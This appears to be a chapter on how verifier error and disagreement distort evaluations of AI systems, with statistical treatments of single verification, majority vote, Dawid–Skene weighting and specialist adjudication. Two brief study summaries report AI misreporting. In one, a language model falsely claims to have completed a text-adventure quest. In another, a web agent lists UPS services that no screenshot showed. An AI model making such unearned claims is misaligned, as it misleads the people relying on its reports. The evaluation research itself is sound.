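### Asking verifiers to look again

A more direct approach is to show verifiers their own verdicts later and ask whether they still agree with them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for VariErr, a dataset of 500 items drawn from ChaosNLI. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the annotator decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The four annotators were master's students and the paper's first author.

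In the first round, annotators chose one or more labels per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later (Chew and colleagues report two months), each annotator read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached and judged whether each made sense for its label. The study counts a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still thought their own explanation made sense.

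One premise stated that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose neutral because the premise gives only the lowest price. One chose entailment, but in the second round all four rejected the explanation for it, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected this reasoning. The study therefore counts the contradiction label as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning.

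Overall, annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. The first round produced 878 different item–label combinations, or 1.76 labels per item, and 129 of them (15%) turned out to be errors. A stricter rule, which required at least two of the three colleagues to accept an explanation, left 1.28 labels per item. Since no item can have more than three labels, at least 71 of the 500 must still have had more than one. So some of the variation remained after fairly serious scrutiny. But these shares are a poor guide to ordinary annotation, because ChaosNLI included only items on which earlier annotators had split.

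The data also suggest that most unpopular labels are not mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, compared with 15% of labels overall. It therefore makes sense to recheck unpopular labels, but a team that deleted them all would mostly be deleting labels that somebody still defended.

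Annotators' second judgements of their own verdicts are imperfect evidence of whether the first were errors. An annotator who withdraws a verdict may have noticed a mistake, but in VariErr they had also just read their colleagues' explanations and may have been persuaded by a bad one. An annotator who keeps a verdict may be repeating a misunderstanding. Of 153 rejected explanations for neutral labels, 92 were rejected by colleagues but not by the annotator who wrote them.

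A reader who changes a label is not always correcting an error. The expert whom Shvets studied had written the labelling scheme, yet agreed only weakly with their own earlier labels (kappa between 0.17 and 0.29, depending on the myth). In two of the three myths, readings often placed the start of the same function one step apart. Counting every changed label as an error would record many mistakes where the boundary between two functions was simply unclear. This finding is exploratory and concerns one reader, but it is a reason not to use self-agreement as a simple error count.

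### The model of Chew and colleagues

Chew and colleagues use VariErr to test a model with a separate term for each kind of disagreement. They start from the view that each item has one right label. When verifier i judges item j on occasion t, the tendency to give the right label is

tendency = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μ is the shared truth about the item, and β is the item's difficulty, which affects every verifier. ρ is the verifier's stable tendency, which might come from expertise or carelessness, and σ is occasion noise such as tiredness. A logistic curve turns the total into a probability, as in the Rasch model. For example, if the total for an ordinary item is 2, a typical verifier is right 88% of the time. A difficulty term of −1.5 lowers that to 62%, and a weak verifier with a ρ of −1 would be right on the same hard item only 38% of the time.

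Replacing μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the verifier's own interpretation of the item, allows an item to have several right labels. A verdict is then an error only if it differs from what that verifier would endorse on reflection.

Two of their invented examples show how δ differs from ρ. In both, one annotator always says "offensive" and the other never does. With "You're being ridiculous", both annotators stand by their verdicts, so they differ in interpretation. With "Whatever you say, boss", both believe that sarcasm is offensive, but the second annotator keeps missing it. Only the later review can separate the two cases, and only if the second annotator notices the sarcasm then. If they miss it again, they will endorse their verdict, and the analysis will count an oversight as a difference in interpretation.

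Because δ is specific to one verifier and one item, separating it from noise would take repeated verdicts from the same verifier on the same item, which VariErr lacks. Chew and colleagues instead look for indirect evidence that annotators have coherent interpretations. If they do, some pairs should consistently accept each other's explanations more than other pairs do. The test models the chance that one annotator accepts another's explanation, with effects for the item, the annotator who wrote the explanation, the annotator who judged it, and the pair.

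If there is one truth and some items are hard, the item variance should be much larger than the other three. If annotators have their own truths, the variances for writers and pairs should be much larger than the item variance. Chew and colleagues would spend the budget on clearer items and instructions in the first case, and on learning more about the verifiers and preserving their disagreement in the second.

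### What the VariErr results show

Before running that test, Chew and colleagues measured error in two simpler ways. The first compared each label with the consensus, which was the label with the most approvals in the second round. The standard deviations were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for what they call trials. The second compared each annotator's work with their own later judgement. The standard deviation for annotators was then 1.19 (a variance of 1.41), and the item variance was about zero. They take this to mean that, on the individual view of truth, disagreement comes mainly from stable differences between annotators.

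That conclusion seems too strong. The second measure records how often annotators disowned their own explanations, so the large annotator variance means that some did so much more often than others. An annotator could disown more explanations by being careless at first and honest on review, or by being unusually self-critical, without holding a different view of the truth. The tiny item variance is also unsurprising. Each item had only about four explanations, and annotators disowned about one in nine, so most items had at most one rejection and there was little chance for a pattern to appear.

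In addition, the trials are two scorings of the same verdicts rather than repeated judgements. Chew and colleagues scored each verdict first on whether the label matched the consensus, then also on whether the explanation made sense. The 0.22 reflects the difference between these two scoring rules, and the study does not directly estimate occasion noise.

Chew and colleagues also found that the odds of an error against the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. But they classed an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the predictor comes from the same judgements as the outcome. An item with only one accepted label is unlikely to have many defensible departures from the consensus. They acknowledge that the measure describes disagreement and does not identify its cause. Features of the text itself, such as sentence length and word overlap,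 predicted almost nothing.

The same problem affects the finding that annotators disowned fewer explanations on ambiguous items. If an annotator disowns the only explanation for a second label, the item may well stop counting as ambiguous, so some of this pattern results from how ambiguous items are defined.

The pairwise test is the most informative of the three analyses:

| Source of variation | Variance | What a large value would mean |
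|---|---|---|
| Annotator who judged | 1.16 | Some annotators accept explanations more readily than others |
| Item | 0.94 | Some items attract explanations that people in general doubt |
| Pair of annotators | 0.23 | Some pairs accept each other's explanations more or less than their general habits predict |
| Annotator who wrote | 0.02 | Some annotators write explanations that people in general doubt |

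Neither prediction holds. On the individual view, 0.02 and 0.23 should be much larger than 0.94, but they are smaller. On the shared view, the item variance should be much larger than everything else, but the variance between judges is larger. Chew and colleagues still conclude that individual truths describe the data better, relying mainly on the effects for judges and pairs.

The judge effect gives that conclusion little support, because it measures leniency, or how readily someone says that an explanation makes sense. Judges can differ in leniency even when there is one right label. The pair effect is more relevant, but in four of the 16 pairs an annotator is judging their own explanations. If people favour their own work, the pair variance will be above zero even when no two annotators share an interpretation.

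The biggest problem is probably that the study had only four annotators. Even if it had measured each person's tendency perfectly, and such tendencies were normally distributed, a variance of 1.41 from four people would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 20. Under the same assumptions, the annotator variance against the consensus, which was only 0.09, would have an interval of about 0.03 to 1.25, which extends past the item variance of 0.55. Five hundred items are enough to estimate reasonably well how much items vary, but four annotators are too few to show much about how annotators vary in general. Chew and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and ask for designs with more raters and repeated measures.

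### Stable habits and defensible judgements

There is better evidence that these four annotators differ in lasting ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to identify which of them had written a given label and explanation. It was right 56.5% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time from averages of 50 examples by the same person. The annotators also had different labelling habits, with one choosing neutral most often and another contradiction. But one annotator also tended to write the longest explanations, and that habit is not a view about the items.

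*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) reports a similar pattern with more people. Participants imagined themselves in everyday emotional situations and rated each one on 17 questions, such as how pleasant or fair it was. The analysis kept 41 of 72 participants after removing incomplete and inattentive responses. For each participant, the researchers calculated how far their ratings departed from the average of other participants' ratings of the same situation. They then split the participant's situations in half and compared the departures in one half with those in the other.

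The departures in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.66. When the researchers shuffled the participants' identities, the correlation fell to about zero. Someone who saw more unfairness than others in one set of situations therefore tended to see more in another. Removing each participant's overall average made no difference, so a general preference for high or low numbers cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that the disagreement was not mostly random.

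The split-half correlation does not show that the unusual ratings were defensible. One question in the study asked whether the participant had thought about the cause of the emotion or tried to shut it out, and a high rating meant shutting it out. On a similar question about attention, a high rating meant paying attention. A participant who missed this reversal would have differed from the others in the same direction throughout, so the two halves of their ratings would have matched very well. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but the correlation could not have revealed it.

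Chew and colleagues make the same point about groups of annotators, who can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same poor shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. Or specialists may agree with specialists and novices with novices, while only the specialists are right.

A team has to look at verifiers' reasons to tell a defensible judgement from a stable mistake. A verifier with a sound minority view can usually give a reason that fits the item and the instructions, and will still hold that view after hearing the other side. A verifier who read the scale backwards will probably change their answer once someone points to the wording. VariErr's explanations are useful because they supply these reasons, whereas a repeat judgement without reasons is a much weaker test.

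### Three hard cases

Suppose five programmers review a function written by an AI system. Four pass it, and the fifth fails it, reporting that it crashes when the input list is empty. A comparison with the consensus would count the fifth as wrong, and asking the others to look again might not help, since they could easily miss the problem a second time. Running the function on an empty list would test the report directly. If the function crashes, the fifth reviewer is right about the facts, regardless of how many others passed it.

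Reviewers may still disagree after they confirm that the function crashes on an empty list. If another part of the program guarantees that the list is never empty, one reviewer may consider the crash harmless while another wants the function to be safe on its own. Both positions are defensible, and the choice between them depends on the project's requirements. The team had to run the code to learn that their disagreement, which began over a fact, was now about which standard to apply.

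Medical answers can be harder to check than code because there may be no equivalent of running it. For example, one professional guideline might recommend starting a screening test at 40 and another at 50. If an AI system recommends 40, physicians trained under the first guideline would pass the answer and those trained under the second would fail it, and each group could give a reason that the other recognises. If the question names the country where the patient lives, and that country follows one of the guidelines, there may be a single right answer. Otherwise, the most accurate label is probably "correct under the first guideline, incorrect under the second", because a majority verdict would mostly reflect which physicians the team hired.

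An answer is not defensible merely because a school of thought supports it. An answer that recommended starting at 70 would be wrong under both guidelines. A later trial might also show that starting at 50 causes more deaths, which would mean that one school had been wrong all along, however stable and well argued its members' verdicts were. So "defensible" has to mean defensible on the evidence available when the verifier judged.

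Disagreement under a vague rubric may reveal very little about either the item or the verifiers. If the only criterion is whether the chatbot's answer is "helpful", both reviewers have followed their instructions, and recording either verdict as an error would be unfair. But it would also be odd to keep the split as a finding about human values, since one more sentence in the rubric would probably remove it.

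Whether the team should change the rubric depends on why it asked. If the institution needs every answer to include the deadline, the team should add that requirement to the rubric. A reviewer who then passes an answer without the deadline has made a mistake, although the same verdict was acceptable under the old wording. If the team wanted to learn what citizens themselves find helpful, adding the requirement would prevent it from finding out.

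## One verifier's judgement as ground truth

A team can only examine disagreement between reviewers if at least two of them check the same output. In many evaluations, only one person checks each output, the team records that verdict as the reference label, and the system's score is the share of items on which it matches the label. If the team had used only one of the two chatbot reviewers, it would have recorded a pass from the first or a fail from the second, with no sign in its results that the label depended on the reviewer.

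The argument against treating such a verdict as ground truth has three premises:

1. A mismatch can mean that the system is wrong, that the verifier is wrong, or that competent verifiers would differ on the item. A match can mean that both are right or that both are wrong.
2. One verdict per item does not show which of these has happened.
3. The score counts matches, so it depends on how often each of them happens.

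The score is therefore not the system's accuracy. The two would be equal if the verifier never erred and every item had one right answer, but single verdicts can't show whether either assumption holds. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several combinations of system and verifier would produce the same data, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

### How far a verifier's errors distort the score

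Suppose that every item is a yes-or-no question with a right answer. The system gives that answer with probability a, and the verifier independently gives the wrong one with probability e. The two match when both are right, with probability a(1 − e), and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The measured score is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

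The formula also covers a verifier who passes or fails outputs directly, passing correct ones with probability 1 − e and incorrect ones with probability e.

If the verifier misjudges 10% of both right and wrong answers (e = 10%), a system that is right 95% of the time scores 85.5% + 0.5% = 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 81% + 1% = 82%. The second system makes twice as many mistakes as the first, but the measured failure rates are 18% and 14%. Of the better system's 14 percentage points of recorded failures, 9.5 are correct answers that the verifier marked wrong. These errors pull every score towards 50%, which raises the scores of weak systems. One that is right 30% of the time would score 34%.

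An analyst who knows e can recover the accuracy by rearranging the formula to a = (score − e) / (1 − 2e). But one verdict per item doesn't reveal e, and a measured score of 86% fits very different systems:

| Verifier's error rate | System's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 14% | 100% |

An error rate of 10% is plausible. Pairs of the ten physicians who judged German clinical answers disagreed on an average of 11 to 20% of them. If each answer was either right or wrong, one physician was mistaken in each disagreement, so the physicians' average error rate was at least 5.5 to 10%.

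### When the system and the verifier make the same mistake

The formula assumes that the verifier is no more likely to err on the items that the system gets wrong. Let c be the share of items on which both are wrong. These shared errors give the system points that it did not earn, while the verifier's other errors, e − c, cost it points that it did. The score becomes

a − e + 2c

Scoring a system against one verifier overstates its accuracy whenever the system shares more than half of the verifier's errors. For example, if the system and the verifier are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items and the system scores 82%, although its true accuracy is 90%. If the system shares seven in ten of the verifier's errors, it scores 94%. If both are wrong on exactly the same items, it scores 100%.

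*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of shared errors. The researchers built an automated judge for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, and hired people to review 106 of one agent's attempts. The reviewers first decided for themselves whether each attempt had succeeded. They then saw the judge's verdict and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. As a result, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure.

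One reviewer described a task in which the agent listed services for each of several UPS collection points. The reviewer initially gave the agent credit because these sounded like normal UPS services, but none of the screenshots showed them. The reviewer had apparently made the same guess as the agent about what the locations offered.

The 31 changes are not all certain to be corrections. Some reviewers may have deferred to the judge, and deferring to a strict judge mostly means changing a success to a failure. In the UPS case, though, the reviewer rechecked the screenshots before agreeing with the judge. If the evaluation had stopped at the first verdict, it would have counted the agent's attempt as a success.

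### Results that changed with the verifier

When the question is vague, the choice of verifier can change a result substantially. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a companion chatbot that writes notes about itself. Its software should have merged repetitive notes but never did, because it compared words by splitting the text at spaces, and the notes were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Ikeda and Ishikawa wanted to know what share of the 184 notes a working version would have merged. This required judging, for pairs of notes, whether there was any point in adding the second if the first was already in the store.

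An automated judge ruled on the pairs, and two members of the research team independently labelled a sample of 100. Ikeda and Ishikawa used the human labels to estimate how often the automated judge was wrong, then reran the merging with those error rates built in. The result depended on whose labels they used:

| Reference | Share of notes merged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automated judge, uncorrected | 25.5% | – |
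| Both coders, on the 58 pairs where they agreed | 37.5% | 22.0–55.7% |
| Coder B alone | 52.2% | 39.1–60.9% |
| Coder A alone | 63.0% | 53.3–69.0% |

Coder A marked 36 pairs as redundant and coder B marked 24, but only nine pairs were marked by both, about as many as expected by chance. A team that used only coder A would have reported 63%, with an interval that excludes coder B's estimate. The interval accounts for the small number of pairs but not for the choice of coder.

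The percentages concern redundant notes, not false statements by Lita about itself. It is also doubtful whether the coders had a right answer to find, because the automated judge's answers depended on how the question was worded. Ikeda and Ishikawa tried three wordings on the fifteen most similar pairs, and the judge merged 100% of them under the first, 6.7% under the second and 40% under the third.

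Bronder (2026) had the same problem in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, despite using a written rubric. A language model played a text adventure and had to declare whether it had completed its quest. The game's code could check that claim, so this part needed no verifier. But Bronder also wanted to know how often the model made an unearned claim and then offered a meaning for the quest in place of a win, with lines such as "the quest was the walking". An AI coder flagged possible cases, and Bronder ruled on them.

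Other raters then judged 28 of the flagged cases. Bronder had confirmed 21 of these, and a second human, a professional game designer, confirmed 26. The language models GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6-terra confirmed 18 and 15, and a third model confirmed 17. All five raters agreed on only nine cases. The share judged genuine ranged from 54% to 93%, depending on the rater.

Bronder suspected that the second coder had misunderstood the instructions, so he rewrote the rules in plain language and sent back the nine cases on which the two humans disagreed. The coder took 2.6 times as long per case but withdrew only two of seven confirmations. Bronder concludes that raters bring their own thresholds and that better instructions don't remove them. Nine cases are too few to establish that, but they suggest that clearer rules would not easily have resolved the disagreements.

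Labels for a more ordinary question, whether an agent completed a task, can also change when someone rechecks them. AgentRewardBench is a set of 1,302 records of web agents' attempts at tasks, with expert labels that researchers use to test automated judges. Rosset and colleagues had one expert re-examine 30 attempts that the original annotators had labelled successful, and the expert rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot. An automated judge that correctly failed this attempt would have been marked wrong under the original label.

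Eight out of 30 is 27%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 44%. Rosset and colleagues re-examined only labelled successes, so this is the share of those successes that the expert rejected. They call it a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of real failures that someone passes. The expert was also just one more verifier, applying Rosset and colleagues' own rules about what counts as success. The mobile screenshot looks like a plain mistake by the original annotators, but some of the other seven rejections may reflect a difference in standards.

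### Checking an automated judge against people

Teams often compare an automated judge with human labels and, if the agreement is good enough, let it grade thousands of outputs. The same formula then applies to the judge instead of the system. If the judge is right 95% of the time and the person labelling the items errs independently on 10% of them, the judge will look 86% accurate. Adjusting the judge to match that person more closely can make it worse, because some of the added agreement may come from copying the person's mistakes.

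Several human verdicts per item can show where the mismatches come from. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, introduced UPHELD, a dataset of everyday conversations in which five people rated each AI-written reply. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Subasic and colleagues measured how well an automated judge matched the winning human label, and grouped the results by how many people had chosen that label:

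| People who chose the winning label | Human annotators | Judge using a 1–5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The judge looks much better on items where people agree. Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. They may be right, but the most common label is also a poor reference when people are divided. If two of five people choose one rating and the other three each choose a different one, another five people could easily have produced a different most common label.

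The figures for human annotators, which appear to be the average share who chose the winning label, help to distinguish between these explanations. On the 1–5 scale, the judge scored 0.13 below the typical annotator on the most divided items and 0.37 below on the unanimous ones. This comparison slightly favours the humans, because their own ratings helped to pick the winning label. The judge's 0.34 on the most divided items is therefore weak evidence against it, since people did not do much better, but its 0.63 on the unanimous items is a real shortfall unless all five people were wrong. A team with one annotator per item would have seen only a combined score, not the three separate rows.

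Validating the judge only on unanimous items would instead overstate how well it agrees with people. The yes-or-no judge matched people on 93% of those items, but they are the quarter of the data on which people found it easiest to agree. Similarly, the automated judge that Ikeda and Ishikawa used had a kappa of 0.42 on the pairs where their coders agreed, but only 0.28 and 0.29 with the individual coders over all 100 pairs.

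The timing of the human verdict also matters. Rosset and colleagues report a kappa of 0.39 between their automated judge and the reviewers before the reviewers saw the judge's reasoning, and 0.63 afterwards, although the judge's verdicts were the same both times.

### The case for a single verifier

Expert time is scarce, and a second verdict on every item doubles the time needed. Bronder needed about three and a half hours for 69 rulings on short passages of text, or about three minutes each. Physicians reading long case histories, or programmers tracing a bug, would presumably need longer.

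For many objective checks, one careful person is enough. If a reviewer runs a function on an empty list and it crashes, having four more people run it would add almost nothing. The check still has to measure the right thing. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that compares the numbers in AI-written explanations with the underlying data. On four items, the program rejected figures that all three human raters accepted, mainly because it treated equal numbers such as 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different.

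The strongest argument for single verification is probably that it covers more items. With 1,000 verdicts, a team can check 1,000 items once or 500 items twice. At a score of 86%, the margin of error from sampling items is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 items and 3 with 500. A problem that affects one item in 500 has an 86% chance of appearing among 1,000 items, against 63% among 500. If the team wants to discover what kinds of failure a system has, the extra items may well be more useful than second verdicts.

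But more items do not remove the distortion. If a system is 95% accurate and the verifier errs 10% of the time, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of 86%. The distortion matters less when the team only wants to know which of two systems is better. If the verifier errs equally often on both, and independently of the systems' own errors, the better system still gets the higher expected score as long as the verifier's error rate is below 50%. The verifier's errors shrink the gap between the expected scores, but additional items help to detect it. A verifier who likes one system's style breaks the assumption and could reverse the order.

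Narrowing the question makes single verification more dependable. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and used a language model to insert one flaw into each. The AI systems under test have to pick the sounder of the two versions, and the reference label is always the original.

The edit typically changes about 2% of a 1,050-word text, so a human validator only has to decide whether some 20 changed words make the experiment worse, not whether the original experiment is good. For a question like that, it is reasonable to give each pair to one qualified validator, cover as many pairs as possible, and have a second person spot-check some of the decisions.

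Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, with an interval of 81 to 91%, based on a sample reviewed by validators with graduate training in computer science or machine learning. That is good enough for many purposes, but it leaves considerable uncertainty in the scores. Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both presentation orders on 77.9% of pairs. If exactly 14% of pairs are invalid, its accuracy on the valid ones could range from 74%, if it was marked correct on every invalid pair, to 91%, if it was marked correct on none.

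The defence of single verification therefore holds when the question leaves little room for different standards, the verifier's errors are rare compared with the difference the team wants to detect, and those errors are unrelated to the system's own. Many checks probably meet these conditions, but a team with one verdict per item is assuming that its check does.

### Testing the defence on a subset

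A team can test much of this assumption without doubling its budget by having a second person judge a random subset of the items. Suppose the measured score is 86% and the two verifiers disagree on 18 of the subset's 100 items. If both err independently at the same rate e, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this probability to 18% gives e = 10%, and the rearranged formula then gives an accuracy of 95%.

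With only 100 items, this correction is rough. The true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 27%, which would put the verifiers' error rate at 6 to 16% and the system's accuracy at 91 to 100%. The subset is more useful for checking whether verifier error is large enough to matter. If the two verifiers agreed on all 100 items, the true rate of disagreement would probably be below 3% and the error rate below about 1.5%. The correction would then change the score by only about one point, and the team could reasonably keep using one verdict per item.

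The subset should include both passes and fails from every system in the comparison. Bronder's second coder saw only cases that the AI coder had already flagged, so Bronder could not tell how many cases the AI coder had missed, and plans to mix in unflagged cases next time. The second verifier should also work without seeing the first verdict, because many reviewers in the study by Rosset and colleagues changed their minds after seeing someone else's reasoning.

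The team then needs to read the disagreements. If they are slips, e is an error rate and the correction makes sense. If the verifiers hold different defensible standards, there is no single accuracy to recover, so the team has to choose a standard or report both results.

The subset can't reveal a mistake that both verifiers make, such as not noticing that the chatbot left out a deadline. To catch that, the team would need a second verdict from someone who works from different information, such as an official who handles the applications.

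## Making one label out of several verdicts

A team that collects second verdicts will sometimes have two different answers when it needs one, such as when it has to decide whether to release a chatbot. Some disagreements are also not worth preserving, because they arose when a verifier overlooked a line or the rubric left out a rule.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue in *Noise* that variation between judges can also be unfair. If two identical customers get different insurance quotes because they had different underwriters, the company has treated them unequally, even if its average quote is exactly right. They recommend a "noise audit", in which several employees judge the same cases independently and the organisation measures the spread. This doesn't require knowing the right answers. At one insurer, two underwriters' quotes for the same case typically differed by 55% of their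 average, while executives had expected about 10%.

The same argument applies to verifiers whose verdicts affect people, such as moderators who remove one person's post and leave up an identical one. But an organisation would also score well in a noise audit if its staff all applied the same bad rule.

### Majority vote

Majority vote takes the verdict that most verifiers gave. If three verifiers each err on 10% of items, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err on the same item. If their errors are independent, meaning that one verifier's mistake on an item doesn't change the chance of another's, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

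Verifiers who share a rubric can easily break this assumption. Suppose a gap in the rubric leads all of them to the wrong verdict on 5% of items, and independent slips on the other items bring each verifier's total error rate to 10%.

| Number of verifiers | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if half of each person's errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
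| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

With shared errors, the majority's error rate never falls below 5%, however many verifiers the team hires. Voting also raises the error rate on items that most people get wrong. If each of three verifiers has a 60% chance of misjudging an item, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time.

Real verifiers' errors are sometimes close to independent. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, had three ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina for diabetic damage on a five-step scale. The reference grades came from three retina specialists, who discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Each ophthalmologist caught 75 or 76% of the cases that the specialists called moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 83.8%, so it still missed about one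 case in six. If their misses had been fully independent, the vote would have caught about 85%.

### Dawid and Skene's method

Majority vote gives a careful verifier and a careless one equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight verifiers without an answer key. As Chew and colleagues summarise it, the method estimates the true labels and each verifier's reliability together. It alternates between the two:

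1. Guess a label for every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out how often each verifier departs from them.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, giving more weight to the verifiers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each possible label in proportion to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

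The full method estimates a verifier's wrong passes and wrong fails separately, but one error rate per person is enough to show how it works. Suppose that verifiers A and B each err on 30% of items and verifier C errs on 5%. A and B pass an answer and C fails it. The probability of these three verdicts is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0245 if the answer should pass

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.0855 if the answer should fail

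If half of all answers deserve to pass, the probability that this one does is 0.0245 / (0.0245 + 0.0855), or 22%, so the method labels it a fail, against the majority. Outweighing C would take four verifiers as weak as A and B. The result also depends on the share of answers that deserve to pass, which the method estimates from the verdicts too. If that share is 90%, the probability for this answer rises to 72%.

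At the start, the team doesn't know the error rates, so it estimates them from how often each verifier departs from the majority. With a large set of items, half of which should pass, this would be 21% for A and B and 11% for C. The figure for C is too high because C is counted as wrong whenever A and B make the same mistake. With these rates, the answer in the example still has a 64% chance of being a pass. Further rounds gradually lower the estimated error rate for C and raise those for A and B, and the probability falls towards 22%. This is possible because C agrees with each of the others on 68% of items, while A and B agree with each other on only 58%. If errors are independent and the verifiers do better than chance, this pattern means that C is the most accurate.

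If errors are not independent, the same reasoning can penalise the best verifier. Suppose that four verifiers check only the eligibility rules in the chatbot's answers, while a fifth also checks for the deadline, and that 20% of the answers have the rules right but omit the deadline. The four always agree, and the fifth disagrees with them on 20% of items. The method would estimate that the four never err and that the fifth is wrong on 20% of items. It would then pass the answers without a deadline with near certainty, and more items of the same kind would make these wrong labels even more certain.

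The result is the same if the fifth verifier holds a different but defensible standard, because the method assumes that each item has one right label. A later extension called GLAD, which Chew and colleagues also describe, adds a difficulty for each item but still assumes one right label. Before trusting a high estimated error rate, a team should read that verifier's reasons or include some items whose answers it has checked in another way.

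### Training and rubrics

Voting and weighting take the verdicts as given, but a team can also try to improve them, which may be necessary even when the verifiers are experts. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* found significant differences between specialists who treat retinal disease every day, and suggested training them specifically in grading images.

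Training needs a standard to aim at, and the choice isn't always obvious. In *Accuracy and reliability of retinal photo grading for diabetic retinopathy*, two local graders in a developing country agreed with each other almost perfectly before training (ICC 0.94). Judged by that agreement alone, they would have seemed to need almost no training, but their ICCs with a standard grader in Australia were only 0.70 and 0.63. However, they agreed more closely with a retina specialist (0.78 and 0.83) than the Australian grader did (0.62), so training them to match the Australian grader could have moved them away from the specialist.

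Rubrics work best when verifiers have been following different rules without knowing it. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the protocol was to refer patients with fatty deposits within one disc diameter of the centre of vision (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye), but some specialists used a limit of two. When the specialists noticed this, they reassessed every image that might be affected. The limit is a convention, though, and Krause and colleagues used two disc diameters for another set of images. A clear rubric made the verdicts consistent within each set, but "needs referral" meant something different in each.

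A more detailed rubric may also save time without changing the labels much. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) had four panels of three retina specialists settle disagreements online. The two panels that used a rubric based on specific image features needed fewer rounds to agree. With or without the rubric, the panels' final grades matched those of a fifth panel, which met in person, about equally well.

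Where verifiers understand the rule but set the bar at different heights, clearer wording may do little, as Bronder found with his second coder.

### Adjudication by specialists

In adjudication, verifiers discuss a disagreement or another verifier settles it. Adjudication has an advantage over voting when one person has seen something the others missed. For example, a specialist who spots a tiny lesion can point it out to two colleagues who would otherwise outvote them.

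This seems to have happened often in the study by Krause and colleagues. Three retina specialists first graded 1,813 images separately, and discussion then changed the majority grade on 113 of them, raising the severity on 97 and lowering it on 16. Of the 210 images that the panel finally called moderate or worse, the specialists had caught between 74 and 82% individually and 88.1% by majority vote. The panel identified the other 25 only through adjudication.

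A specialist also reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease. In 16%, the majority and the panel disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate. Some boundaries between grades were also unclear at first, and many disagreements disappeared once the specialists agreed on more precise definitions.

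These figures do not directly show that adjudication made the grades more accurate, because the panel's own consensus was the reference standard. The algorithm that Krause and colleagues trained provides some indirect evidence that it did. Sharper images only slightly improved the algorithm's detection of mild or worse disease when they scored it against the specialists' majority vote. Against the adjudicated grades, the area under the curve (the chance that the algorithm ranks a diseased image above a healthy one) rose from 0.952 to 0.984. Sharper images should help most with tiny lesions, so the adjudicated grades probably recorded real lesions that the vote had missed. But Krause and colleagues had tuned the algorithm on images adjudicated in the same way, so it may partly have learned the conventions of such panels.

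Adjudicated grades also seem to depend little on which specialists sit on the panel. The five panels in the study by Ali and colleagues graded the same 499 images, and weighted kappa between the in-person panel and each online panel ranged from 0.92 to 0.96.

Simpler procedures can be almost as repeatable when the verifiers are very experienced. *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared single readers, majority vote, and two readers with a senior adjudicator, running each procedure twice on images of 129 eyes. The readers had more than ten years of experience, and weighted kappa between the two runs was above 0.8 for all three procedures. Majority vote had the highest kappa, but it left 11% of images ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the others. If those were the hardest images, excluding them may have raised its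 kappa. Domalpally and colleagues prefer two readers with an adjudicator because it loses less data.

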